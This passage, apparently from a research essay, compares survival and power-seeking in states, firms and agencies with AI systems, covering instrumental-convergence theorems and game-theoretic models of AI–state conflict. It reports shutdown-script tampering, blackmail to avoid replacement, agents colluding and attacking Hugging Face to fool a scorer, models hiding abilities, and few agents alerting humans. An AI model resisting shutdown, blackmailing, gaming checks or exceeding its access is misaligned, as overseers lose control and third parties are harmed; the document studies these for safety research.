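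Lemke also finds that losing a conflict makes a state more likely to die, but winning one doesn't make it last longer. If that is right, competition between states has selected for avoiding defeat rather than for conquest. Waltz's theory explains this more easily than Mearsheimer's.

States don't seem to get better at surviving as they age. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest several possible causes, including growing inequality and environmental damage. International organisations, by contrast, are most at risk in their first few decades, and the risk for listed companies hardly changes with age. A general drive to survive would not easily explain all three patterns.

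Some states end by choice. Czechoslovakia divided into two countries at the end of 1992 without a war. Polls suggested that most citizens wanted to keep the country together, but there was no referendum. Václav Klaus and Vladimír Mečiar, who had won that year's elections in the Czech and Slovak halves, couldn't agree on economic reform or on how much power the federal government should have. They negotiated the split, and each led one of the new states.

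This is close to a takeover bid that offers the directors more senior jobs elsewhere. The leaders let the state end because they had little to lose. But the federal parliament also voted for the split, and so abolished itself, which is hard to explain by its members' ambition. East Germany had given up its independence in 1990 by joining West Germany. Its people had voted for parties that promised this, and nobody with enough power to save the state wanted to.

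### Managers who are safe from takeovers

If managers want bigger companies for their own sake, they should build them when shareholders can't stop them. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003) tests this using laws that 30 American states passed between 1985 and 1991. The laws made hostile takeovers harder, which protected managers from one of the main punishments for doing a bad job.

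Each state's laws applied to companies incorporated there, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in the same local economy in, say, Ohio, only one of which belonged to a company with newly protected managers. Their data covered American manufacturing from the 1970s to the mid-1990s.

Managers protected from takeovers built fewer new factories and closed fewer old ones. They paid their workers slightly more, especially white-collar staff, and productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that most managers would rather have a quiet life than build an empire, since opening a factory is hard work and closing one means a fight with its workers.

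Companies can expand by buying other companies as well as by building factories. *Playing It Safe?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2016) used the same laws to study acquisitions, and found that protected managers bought companies in other lines of business. These purchases lost money for shareholders but made the buyer less likely to get into difficulty. A manager who bought a steady food company to balance a risky electronics business would be expanding for safety. From outside, this kind of expansion looks like power-seeking, and only the choice of target shows the motive.

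The laws may be a less clean test than they appear. *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry, 2018) points out that other laws and court decisions already protected some managers, and that some companies had lobbied for the new laws. It shows that several published results based on these laws change once researchers account for this. I still put some weight on Bertrand and Mullainathan's comparison, because it looks at what managers did with their freedom rather than what they said they wanted.

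### Officials and their budgets

The economist William Niskanen (1971), in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, argued that officials try to get the largest budget they can. He thought that their pay, reputation and influence tend to grow with the budget, and that the politicians who approve it often don't know what the agency's work costs.

Suppose a city council values the first safety inspection of the year at £100 and each further one at £1 less than the one before. Each inspection costs £60. The council would do best with 40, since each further one would be worth no more than it costs. But if only the agency knows the cost, it can offer a package of 80 inspections for £4,800 and refuse to discuss anything smaller. The package is worth about £4,800 to the council, so the council has no reason to turn it down, and the agency ends up twice the size that would be best for the council.

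In *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat*, André Blais and Stéphane Dion (1991) collected tests of the theory and found good support for the idea that officials usually ask for more money, but much less for the idea that they benefit from getting it. For example, Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, found little connection between the growth of US federal agencies and their employees' pay.

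Julie Dolan (2002), in *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?*, compared how much senior US officials and the general public thought the government should spend. In most areas the officials wanted to spend less than the public did. But their survey answers may differ from what they request at budget time, and an official could favour a smaller government while wanting her own department to grow.

Niskanen later revised his theory, arguing that officials try to maximise the part of the budget left over after they have paid for the work, because they can spend it as they like. An agency might therefore turn down a large new programme that brought a lot of work but little spare money. The revised theory is more plausible but harder to test, because outsiders seldom know how much of a budget is spare.

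### Reducing dependence on others

The best evidence that companies seek something like power comes from research on *resource dependence*, the theory that organisations depend on others for money, materials and approval, and try to become less vulnerable. A carmaker with only one battery supplier, for example, might buy the supplier, set up a joint venture with it, or put one of the supplier's executives on its own board.

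*Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory* (Johannes Drees and Pursey Heugens, 2013) combined 157 tests of the theory. As the theory predicts, companies that depended more on others formed more alliances, joint ventures and shared boards, and bought more companies. Doing so tended to give them more autonomy and made others more willing to accept them as legitimate.

Autonomy is close to power as defined here, because a company that can't be cut off has more options. The results also fit instrumental convergence, since companies in very different businesses used the same means. But profit alone would give the carmaker a reason to secure its batteries, just as it gave Axelrod's restaurant chain a reason to fight regulations. A company that stops expanding once its supplies are safe also isn't maximising power.

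### Great powers that cut back

Mearsheimer's theory predicts that states will hold on to whatever power they have. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent's *Graceful Decline?* (2011) examines what great powers do when they start to fall behind. It identifies 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power dropped in the ranking by economic size and stayed down for at least five years.

The declining power retrenched in 11 to 15 of these cases, depending on how strictly one defines retrenchment. It cut its military spending, shrank its forces or gave up some commitments abroad. Six of the 15 later regained their place, but none of the powers that refused to retrench did.

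Three clear refusals to retrench are too few to show that retrenchment caused the recoveries. Countries in milder trouble may have found it easier both to cut back and to recover. A state trying to maximise its power might also retrench for a while if it expected to be stronger later. MacDonald and Parent's cases are better evidence against the idea that great powers cling to every commitment than against the idea that they seek power in the long run.

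Declining powers also don't have the best chances to expand, so the behaviour of states that are far ahead would be more revealing. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It didn't use them to conquer the Soviet Union, although it did build a large network of alliances and bases. We can't conclude much from one case.

| | How long it lasts | How it usually ends | Does it expand when it can? |
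|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | Half are gone in about 10 years | Another company buys it or merges with it | Protected managers build fewer factories, but some buy other companies to be safer |
| International organisation | About two-fifths of those created since 1815 have ended | A successor replaces it, or its members dissolve it | Some widen their missions; nobody seems to have counted how many pass up the chance |
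| US federal agency | 62 per cent of those created between 1946 and 1997 have ended | Politicians abolish or reorganise it | Officials usually ask for more money, but gain little from it personally |
| State | Half of those on an 1816 map are gone; few have ended since 1945 | Conquest, absorption or union with another state | Most declining great powers cut back; the evidence on rising ones is thin |

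### Did they try?

These death rates don't show whether organisations try to survive. A company that goes bankrupt may have fought to the end, and a zombie organisation may last fifty years without doing anything to keep itself going. To find out whether organisations seek to persist, we need to look at what they do when they have a choice and what they are willing to give up to survive.

Company sales are useful evidence because directors decide whether to recommend a bid, and researchers can see what the directors gained from the sale. Jay Hartzell, Eli Ofek and David Yermack (2004), in *What's in It for Me?*, studied chief executives who sold their companies. Shareholders tended to receive a lower price when the chief executive had negotiated a special bonus or larger severance payment, as some did. These chief executives may have accepted worse offers in return for personal rewards. If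 so, they cared more about their own position than about the company's survival or its owners' money. But these companies may instead have been worth less to begin with.

Debre and Dijkstra's results contain a similar clue about international organisations. A large staff protected an organisation from being abolished but not from being replaced by a successor. Officials can often move to the successor and keep their jobs and pensions, so they have less reason to resist replacement. If they cared about the organisation itself, we would expect them to resist both. The sample included only 16 replacements, so the difference could be due to chance. Governments may also prefer to replace a large organisation rather than abolish it because they still need its work done.

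A better test would record organisations' efforts to survive before anyone knew which had succeeded. Researchers could list the organisations that lost a major source of money in a given year and count how many lobbied for new funds, looked for new tasks or cut pay to keep going. They could then compare organisations whose staff had guaranteed jobs elsewhere with those whose staff did not. If guaranteed jobs made the lobbying stop, the staff had been protecting themselves. If it continued, we would have to look for an aim that belonged to the organisation, or at least for people who believed in its work.

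Charities with a closing date are another promising case. The American businessman Julius Rosenwald required his foundation to spend all its money within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the trustees closed the foundation in 1948, nine years before the deadline. Researchers could check how many other foundations with such a rule have kept to it, and how many have gone to court to have it removed.

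## Do AI systems seek power more than organisations do?

Julius Rosenwald's trustees closed his foundation early, and many companies and states have given up their independence with little resistance. An AI system might be more likely to resist being shut down or controlled. Some researchers have tried to prove this mathematically, and others have observed what AI systems do when they have the chance to resist.

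### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2021) models an agent that moves between a limited number of states of the world. Each state gives it a reward, and it always takes the path with the highest total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less.

Suppose a robot can either turn itself off for good or enter a workshop, where it can switch freely between two jobs. Being off, doing the first job and doing the second are worth 0, 50 and 100 points an hour, in an order we don't know. In four of the six possible orders, one of the jobs is worth 100, so the robot enters the workshop. In the other two, being off is worth 100, so it turns itself off.

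Turner and colleagues define the power that an agent has in a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in that state now, and V(s) is the most the agent can collect from now on. Each hour's delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, which is less than 1. E averages over all the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front turns the total into an hourly rate. The robot has a power of 50 when it is off, because it can collect only the reward for being off. In the workshop its power is about 83, because it can choose the better job.

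The theorem generalises this example to any two states where everything the robot could do from the first matches, after some relabelling, something it could do from the second. Whatever we initially believed about the rewards, at least as many ways of reshuffling them give the second state more power than the first as give it less. A companion theorem shows that heading for the state with more options also tends to be the best choice, provided the robot can't reach either state by another route. This excludes a robot that can do something else first and come back to the choice later, as a company often can with a takeover.

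An agent that is switched off has no options, so Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents would tend to avoid being switched off. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that agents which care about the distant future would gather resources at the expense of everyone else. Gathering resources in this way is what would make such agents rivals to companies and states.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

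Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems fall far short of showing that AI systems would try to take over. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, a company might benefit greatly if its rival's factory burned down, but we can't infer from this that it will set the factory on fire.

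Thorstad also points out that "power" in the theorems only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever those are. An agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in this sense. To conclude that an agent would disempower humanity, we would need to know its goals and how much else it would sacrifice for them.

His cleverest objection replaces the "off" state with a place he calls Dreamland, which agents can never leave but where they can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting different sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the workshop has two, the robot's favourite state is in Dreamland 98 per cent of the time. So either we can make powerful machines safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a clever machine will see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another. The second is more plausible, but it means we can't predict much about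 what an agent will do from the number of options it has. We first have to know which differences between those options it cares about, and the theorem doesn't specify that.

Reshuffling the rewards raises a similar problem, because an agent acts on the goals it has, not on a reshuffled version of them. The theorem is relevant to a real AI system only if training could easily have given the system the reshuffled goals instead. However, the theorem does not account for how likely training is to produce each goal. Developers who train a system to write software might accidentally produce one that prioritises passing tests over writing software that works, but they are much less likely to produce one whose goal is unrelated to software.

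Gallow accepts that an AI with random desires would lean towards keeping them. He finds that it would also lean towards choices that leave less to luck and give it more choices later, but he finds no such lean towards survival or gathering resources. For example, taking over a dairy would delay an AI that only wanted to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Even the lean towards keeping its desires is open to dispute, because Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

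### Options that can't be ranked

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents with unknown goals would seek power. If one option lets an agent do everything another option does, and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. Free information is an example, because an agent that learns something can still do whatever it would have done without knowing it.

In real choices, one set of options rarely contains the other. Suppose a company can buy a mine, which would let it choose later between outcomes a and b, or a shipping line, which would let it choose between c and d. Neither set contains the other, so on this definition neither purchase gives the company more power. Even if we called the purchases equal, because swapping the labels turns one pair into the other, we couldn't predict which one the company will buy.

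Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, and leaves the rest at a sixth each. If good outcomes are worth 1 and bad ones 0, the agent can expect:

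| | If it can rule out one outcome | If it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Only one outcome is bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that would accept almost any outcome, like a state whose only fear is invasion, wants the power to prevent the one outcome it can't accept. If an agent would accept only one outcome, like a laboratory that needs a particular breakthrough, it wants the power to bring that outcome about. Both want power, but they would choose different options, so we can't tell which option is "more powerful" without knowing something about their goals.

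### When nearly everything is on offer

This difficulty disappears if the agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it chooses with certainty. Whatever its goals, no other position could serve them better. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so he thinks instrumental convergence matters most for agents that could get that much power.

How much an agent should risk for near-absolute power depends on what it already has. Suppose success would bring its favourite outcome, worth 100 to it, and a failed attempt is worth 0. An agent that can expect 10 without making the attempt should try whenever its chance of success is above 10 per cent, while one that can already expect 90 should try only if the chance is above 90 per cent.

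Few organisations have had the chance to win almost everything. A company that buys its last rival still has to deal with customers, courts and its own staff, and Mearsheimer thinks that even the strongest state can't realistically rule the world. If a company values what it has at 25 and the most it could end up with at 30, it needs more than an 83 per cent chance of success to justify risking everything. Companies and states may therefore have held back because they had so little to gain, and their restraint is weak evidence of what an AI system would do if it could win almost everything.

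The same argument makes it hard to learn from AI systems that behave well. The systems researchers have tested so far were not within reach of near-absolute power either, so their good behaviour is no more reassuring than a company's. Bad behaviour is more informative, because it shows what a system will do even for a small gain.

### Models that don't want to stop

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI systems might escape human control, gave models a series of simple maths problems in 2025. Partway through, it warned them that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. The models could tamper with the shutdown program. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs. When its instructions said to allow the shutdown, it still tampered with the program in 7 of 100.

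Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that o3's instructions were ambiguous about which took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they told it explicitly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and it stopped tampering. Palisade later found that some other models, including Grok 4, sometimes tampered even when instructed not to, and that the wording of the instructions greatly affected how often they did.

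Even if the models resisted being switched off only to finish their maths problems, the task still gave them a reason to survive, much like that of Omohundro's chess-playing robot. The maths problems can't distinguish a system that tries to survive for the sake of a task from one that would try to survive anyway. To tell them apart, we would have to threaten to switch off a model that had finished its work.

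In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues had 16 models handle email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to save itself, which makes blackmail more likely than it would be in a real office. When they asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those where it said it was being tested.

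A model that recognises it is being tested can therefore look much better behaved than it is. It could also look worse, if it treats the scenario as a story and plays the villain. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Keeping one's job is also a limited goal. A human manager who blackmailed a colleague to avoid being sacked would be behaving very badly, but we wouldn't conclude that he wanted to run the company.

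### Models that run a shop

A business would be a good place to look for power-seeking in a model, since money is useful for almost anything. *Vending-Bench* (Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, 2025) gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine, and charges it $2 a day. The model has to order stock, set prices and keep the business running for months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer, ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for a person who did the same task.

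Its results varied enormously from run to run. In one, it wrongly concluded that the business had failed, tried to close it, and reported the continuing $2 charge to the FBI as a crime. An agent that wanted money or power above all else wouldn't have stopped trading. Models at this point weren't steady enough to pursue any goal for long, so they resembled power-seekers less than most people who run a small shop do.

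They soon became steadier. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had made about $8,000 on average in a newer version lasting a simulated year. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, and it got the operators of rival machines to agree on prices. But its instructions had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so it was pursuing the goal it had been given, though more ruthlessly than most owners would want.

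As with Axelrod's restaurant chain, we can't tell whether the model is seeking profit or power, because both goals predict that it will make as much money as it can. A better test would tell the model to earn $1,000 and then stop. If it kept expanding after earning the $1,000, it would be pursuing something beyond its task.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of their hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a practice program using one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's developers estimate that the task is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs.

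OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the fullest independent account of what happened, was written by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data.

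The agents did this just to pass a test. They had already worked out how to produce the proof that the test asked for, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting it the wrong way. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face's computers about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never set up this check, and the agents could have passed by handing in what they had.

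METR used an AI system to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each agent could have more than one label. The system labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or for records of earlier attempts. It labelled 66 as having a broader interest in getting login details or shared computing resources, and 21 as trying to help the other agents. The researchers didn't have time to check the labels in detail, so the exact numbers may be wrong.

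Passing a test is a very local goal. The interest in login details looks more like instrumental convergence, because agents with different tasks all sought access that might be useful. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something worth sharing. But there is little sign that they sought any of this for use after the test. They were seeking power to pass it, much as a company might buy a politician's support to win one contract.

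The agents also did not try very hard to stay alive. They volunteered for some of the group's experiments that could ruin their own tasks or crash them for good. In one case, another agent approved on condition that the volunteer accept "permadeath". An agent with plenty of computing time left hesitated, then judged the sacrifice "rational" because it concluded that its own prospects were already close to zero.

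This may not be altruism, because many of the agents that volunteered were nearly out of time or believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did, so they had little to lose. The agent that invented one of these risky experiments planned to try it, but backed out when it realised that the experiment might spoil its own result. A desire to pass the test fits this evidence better than a desire to survive for its own sake, since an agent that wants to pass will protect its life while it can still pass and give it up readily when it can't.

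### Were they one agent or a crowd?

In some ways the agents worked together better than people do. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours joined the attack. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and agents running out of time handed their notes to others. METR saw no free-riding. It thinks the group did things that no single agent of similar ability could have, partly because only a group can run an experiment that destroys the agent running it.

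This is more impressive than the experiments in which teams of AI agents planned worse than single agents. But the agents fell short of the perfect cooperation that Yudkowsky supposed copies would achieve, even though about 95 per cent of them were copies of the same experimental model. They overwrote one another's work and impersonated one another by mistake. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody answered.

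The result resembled a hastily founded company, with managers, specialists, a right of veto and, eventually, signatures to prove who had sent a message. It also depended on its managers. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside had ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply. But a later group of agents rediscovered the message board and began using the signatures, so some of the organisation's practices outlasted the members who had invented them.

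The agents differed most from a human organisation in how few objected. People who doubt that companies could get away with a massive conspiracy argue that some employee would talk. A search of the agents' records found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it and didn't look for one.

They understood that what they were doing was wrong, or at least forbidden. One of the agents in July noted that the attack was outside its assignment, and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is some evidence against one of Thorstad's arguments. He told GPT-4o, an older model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible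 moral reasons, which he took as a sign that advanced systems are less likely to pursue a badly specified goal at any cost.

Moral understanding did restrain a few of them. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of some private data because it would have deceived a real person, and the agent that had suggested the plan dropped it. Attacking a company is also far from disempowering humanity, so Thorstad's main conclusion still holds. But his example shows only that a model can recognise a bad plan when asked about it. We can't assume that the model will reject the same plan when it is working on a task and other agents have already started carrying the plan out.

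There are reasons to be cautious about the whole account. The records were so long that the researchers relied on an AI system, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the researchers. The investigation also didn't cover how the agents had learned to behave this way. One OpenAI researcher said the agents' training had rewarded collaboration in some cases, which might explain their loyalty to the group without any deeper motive.

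### What would settle it?

On this evidence, AI agents are quicker than most companies to break rules for a small goal, and one of them is less likely to object. It is harder to say whether they seek power more than companies do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. We can't turn 44 into a rate without knowing how many opportunities the agents had, and we have no matching figure for companies.

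The most direct test is to see what agents do with power once they no longer need it. Researchers could give an agent wide access to a company's simulated computer systems, let it finish its task, and ask it to hand the access back. If it complied, that would suggest it had sought the access for the task. An agent that kept a copy of the passwords, or took on new work as an excuse to keep them, would be behaving like the soft-drinks maker that keeps collecting political allies after the sugar tax has failed.

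Researchers could also test whether agents seek power when it slows them down. Suppose an agent can finish a job in one hour, or in two hours by a route that leaves it in control of the computer. An agent with no goal beyond the job should always take the shorter route. Teams of people could play the same game under the same rules for comparison. If the AI agents chose the longer route more often than the people did, and kept doing so when the delay lowered their score, they would be seeking power for reasons beyond the task.

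If Tarsney is right, agents that behave well when they could gain a little might behave very differently when they could gain nearly everything. A simulation could test this by raising the stakes step by step, from control of one computer to control of a whole simulated economy. But higher stakes also make it more obvious to the agents that the situation isn't real, and Claude's blackmail results show how much an agent's behaviour can depend on whether it believes the situation is real.

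The obvious way to test what caused the Hugging Face attack would be to run the same agents again with tasks they could solve. If they left the message board alone, the impossible tasks caused the attack. If they still gathered access they didn't need, the cause would be something in the agents themselves. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data. That would be difficult here, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack and stopped its own researchers from using it.

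## How a contest between an AI system and a state or company could go

OpenAI could deactivate the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because it owned the model and controlled the computers it ran on. A government has more ways to stop an AI system. It can send police to a data centre, cut off the electricity, freeze bank accounts and block exports of chips. Most people will cooperate because they accept officials' right to give such orders.

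An AI system would start without the resources of a state or company. It would have the advantages that Yudkowsky lists, such as speed and the ability to copy itself, but every copy would need somebody else's chips and electricity. The system might do better by persuading officials or executives to act for it, since it could then use their authority and money.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people can switch off a weak AI system, and that an overwhelmingly strong one could defeat people at almost no risk to itself. The paper focuses on the wide range of cases between these extremes, where the AI system has some chance of winning and a good deal to lose. The outcome then depends on what each side expects from a fight and whether it can trust the other to keep a bargain.

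### Why not make a deal?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight, given that war is costly. Even a state that expects to gain from a war would gain more by getting the same result without fighting. There should therefore be some agreement that both sides prefer to war, and a good explanation of a war has to show what prevented them from reaching it.

Salib and Goldstein apply this to people and AI systems. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20 per cent of what they are fighting over. Each side can then expect 40 per cent from a war, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than that. Such divisions also exist when the sides are unequal. If the AI system has only a 10 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 8 per cent and the people can expect 72 per cent, which leaves 20 per cent to bargain over.

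James Fearon found two convincing reasons why such bargains fail. The first is that leaders know things about their own strength and determination that the other side doesn't, and they can gain by misleading it. A state might exaggerate its strength to get better terms. An AI system might instead hide its abilities until it was safe to reveal them, which would make tests of those abilities hard to trust.

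Fearon's other reason is the *commitment problem*, in which a bargain would suit both sides but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it. Between states, no court can force anyone to keep a promise. (He was less convinced that some disputes are impossible to divide, such as which prince should sit on the throne of Spain, because the winner can usually compensate the loser. Control of an AI system may also be easier to divide than it looks, since its owner could let it run on a fixed share of the company's computers.)

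In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that missing information can't explain every war. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually know each other's strength well, yet many of these wars continue. Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Powell shows that several kinds of commitment problem have the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. The side about to become weaker would accept a promise of good treatment, but it can't count on the other side to keep it once the balance has changed.

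### A fight that neither side should want

Suppose a state and an AI system are competing for control of a country's computing power, which is worth 100 in each of two periods. A fight costs each side 10, and the winner takes control for both periods. The state would win a fight now with probability 0.8, so fighting now is worth

0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150

If the state waits, it can get at most 100 in the first period. Suppose the AI system grows stronger in the meantime and would win a fight in the second period with probability 0.7. It would expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from fighting, so it won't accept less than 60. That leaves the state with at most 40 in the second period and 140 in total, so the state fights now even if the AI system offers it everything in the first period.

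| AI system's chance of winning later | Least it will accept later | Most the state can get by waiting | State's gain from fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30 | 170 | 150 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 140 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 120 | 150 |

The state is indifferent if the AI system's chance of winning later is 0.6, and fights now if it is higher. Fighting now is also bad for the AI system, which can expect only 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. If the AI system could bind itself to take just 45 in the second period, the state would get 155 and both sides would be better off. But the AI system could get 60 by fighting once it was strong, so the state has no reason to believe the promise. The state therefore attacks, even though it isn't greedy for power and the AI system has done nothing yet.

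The example assumes the state knows how strong the AI system will become. Suppose instead the state thinks the AI system's later chance of winning will be either 0.4 or 0.7. It will wait unless it thinks 0.7 is at least twice as likely as 0.4. An AI system that expects to become strong therefore has a reason to make the state think it won't.

Copying also changes the calculation, because the state's victory might not last. Suppose that in a quarter of the cases where the state wins, a hidden copy survives and recovers enough strength to leave the state only 40 in the second period. Fighting now would then be worth 138, slightly less than waiting. The state therefore has less reason to attack an AI system early if the system is hard to eliminate, though the state would also have less protection later.

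Powell describes another reason to fight, which doesn't require a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money for as long as the rival exists. Suppose the state can stay ahead of the AI system only by spending 30 each period on monitoring and spare equipment, and would lose even more if it stopped. Even if the state keeps everything, that spending leaves it with 140, so it would do better to pay once for a fight that removes the threat.

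These calculations show when a fight is tempting, but they don't predict whether one will happen. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. It compares explaining why a particular war started to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Could property rights keep the peace?

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein think the law makes a fight more likely, because it treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company can delete or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and the police and courts will support the company. They model the result as a game between humans and AI systems. An attack by humans includes shutting a system down or retraining it, and an attack by AI systems means anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are:

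| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI systems leave humans alone | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000. Each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish AI systems won't help, because a system that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose.

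A law against deleting AI systems might not help either. It would make people worse off by forcing them to keep running systems they had no use for, so the systems would expect people to repeal it. People would have even more reason to repeal it if they expected AI systems to become stronger.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damage, which companies already have. An AI system could then design a vaccine in return for computing time and use that time as it liked. At present its owner could take whatever it earned. Courts can enforce a contract for a vaccine, but a contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Both sides also gain from each trade. If every trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 that either could get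 from a successful attack.

This ingenious argument depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein don't discount later gains, and say that discounting would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discounting is very light. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/d, which is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.06 per cent. This allows a discount of about 20 per cent a year with daily trades, but less than 1 per cent with monthly trades. A small risk that trading will break down has the same effect as discounting.

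Cooperation also depends on trust, because even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, each side does better to attack if it expects the other to. With 1,667 trades ahead, a side should cooperate only if it is 99.9 per cent sure that the other will. That threshold falls to 50 per cent with 2,000 trades and to about 17 per cent with about 3,300. Salib and Goldstein accept that both sides might attack out of fear, but they hope that granting the rights would signal that people meant to cooperate.

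### What would people have to sell?

Trade can keep the peace only while people can provide something AI systems want. Salib and Goldstein think this could last long after machines are better than people at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her tax return in half an hour, but she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it because her half-hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI system that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for work it valued more.

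They admit that this fails if energy is the scarce resource, because people need energy to live. The AI system would then do better to take the energy and let them starve. The same problem arises with anything people need that an AI system could also use. Suppose a village's work is worth 30 to an AI system, and the system could get 50 from the village's land if nobody lived there. Trading with the village is better than ignoring it, but seizing the land is better still unless the system would lose at least 20 in a fight. Comparative advantage explains why the stronger side might trade rather than do all the work itself, but not why it would trade rather than steal.

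Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases was about to become many times stronger than the other.

Trade with AI systems could itself cause such a shift in power, because the computing time they earn may make them more capable. Powell's analysis also covers bargains in which a concession, such as strategic territory, makes the other side stronger and leads to further demands. In the worked example, where the AI system's later chance of winning is 0.7, the state would wait if trade in the first period were worth more than 10 to it. If the trade also raised that chance to 0.9, it would have to be worth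 more than 30.

To reduce this danger, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence, and would make them disclose what they use their computing power for. They would also deny them general rights to privacy and to copy themselves. People could also make an AI system lose more by attacking, for example with an off switch that works some of the time, or a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. If such threats raised the AI system's losses in a fight from 10 to 30, the state in the worked example would fight only if the AI system's later chance of winning was above 0.8.

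Their reassurance that, at worst, rights would only delay a fight is less convincing, and they later qualify it. Delay would be dangerous for the state in the example because it would face a stronger opponent later. Rights would do the most harm if an AI system that people might have defeated used them to become too strong to defeat.

The proposal also depends on the AI system treating shutdown as a disaster. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did not treat it that way once they expected to fail their test. A system like that might let its owner switch it off, so giving it property would do little to make people safer.

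### Taking over a company's legal identity

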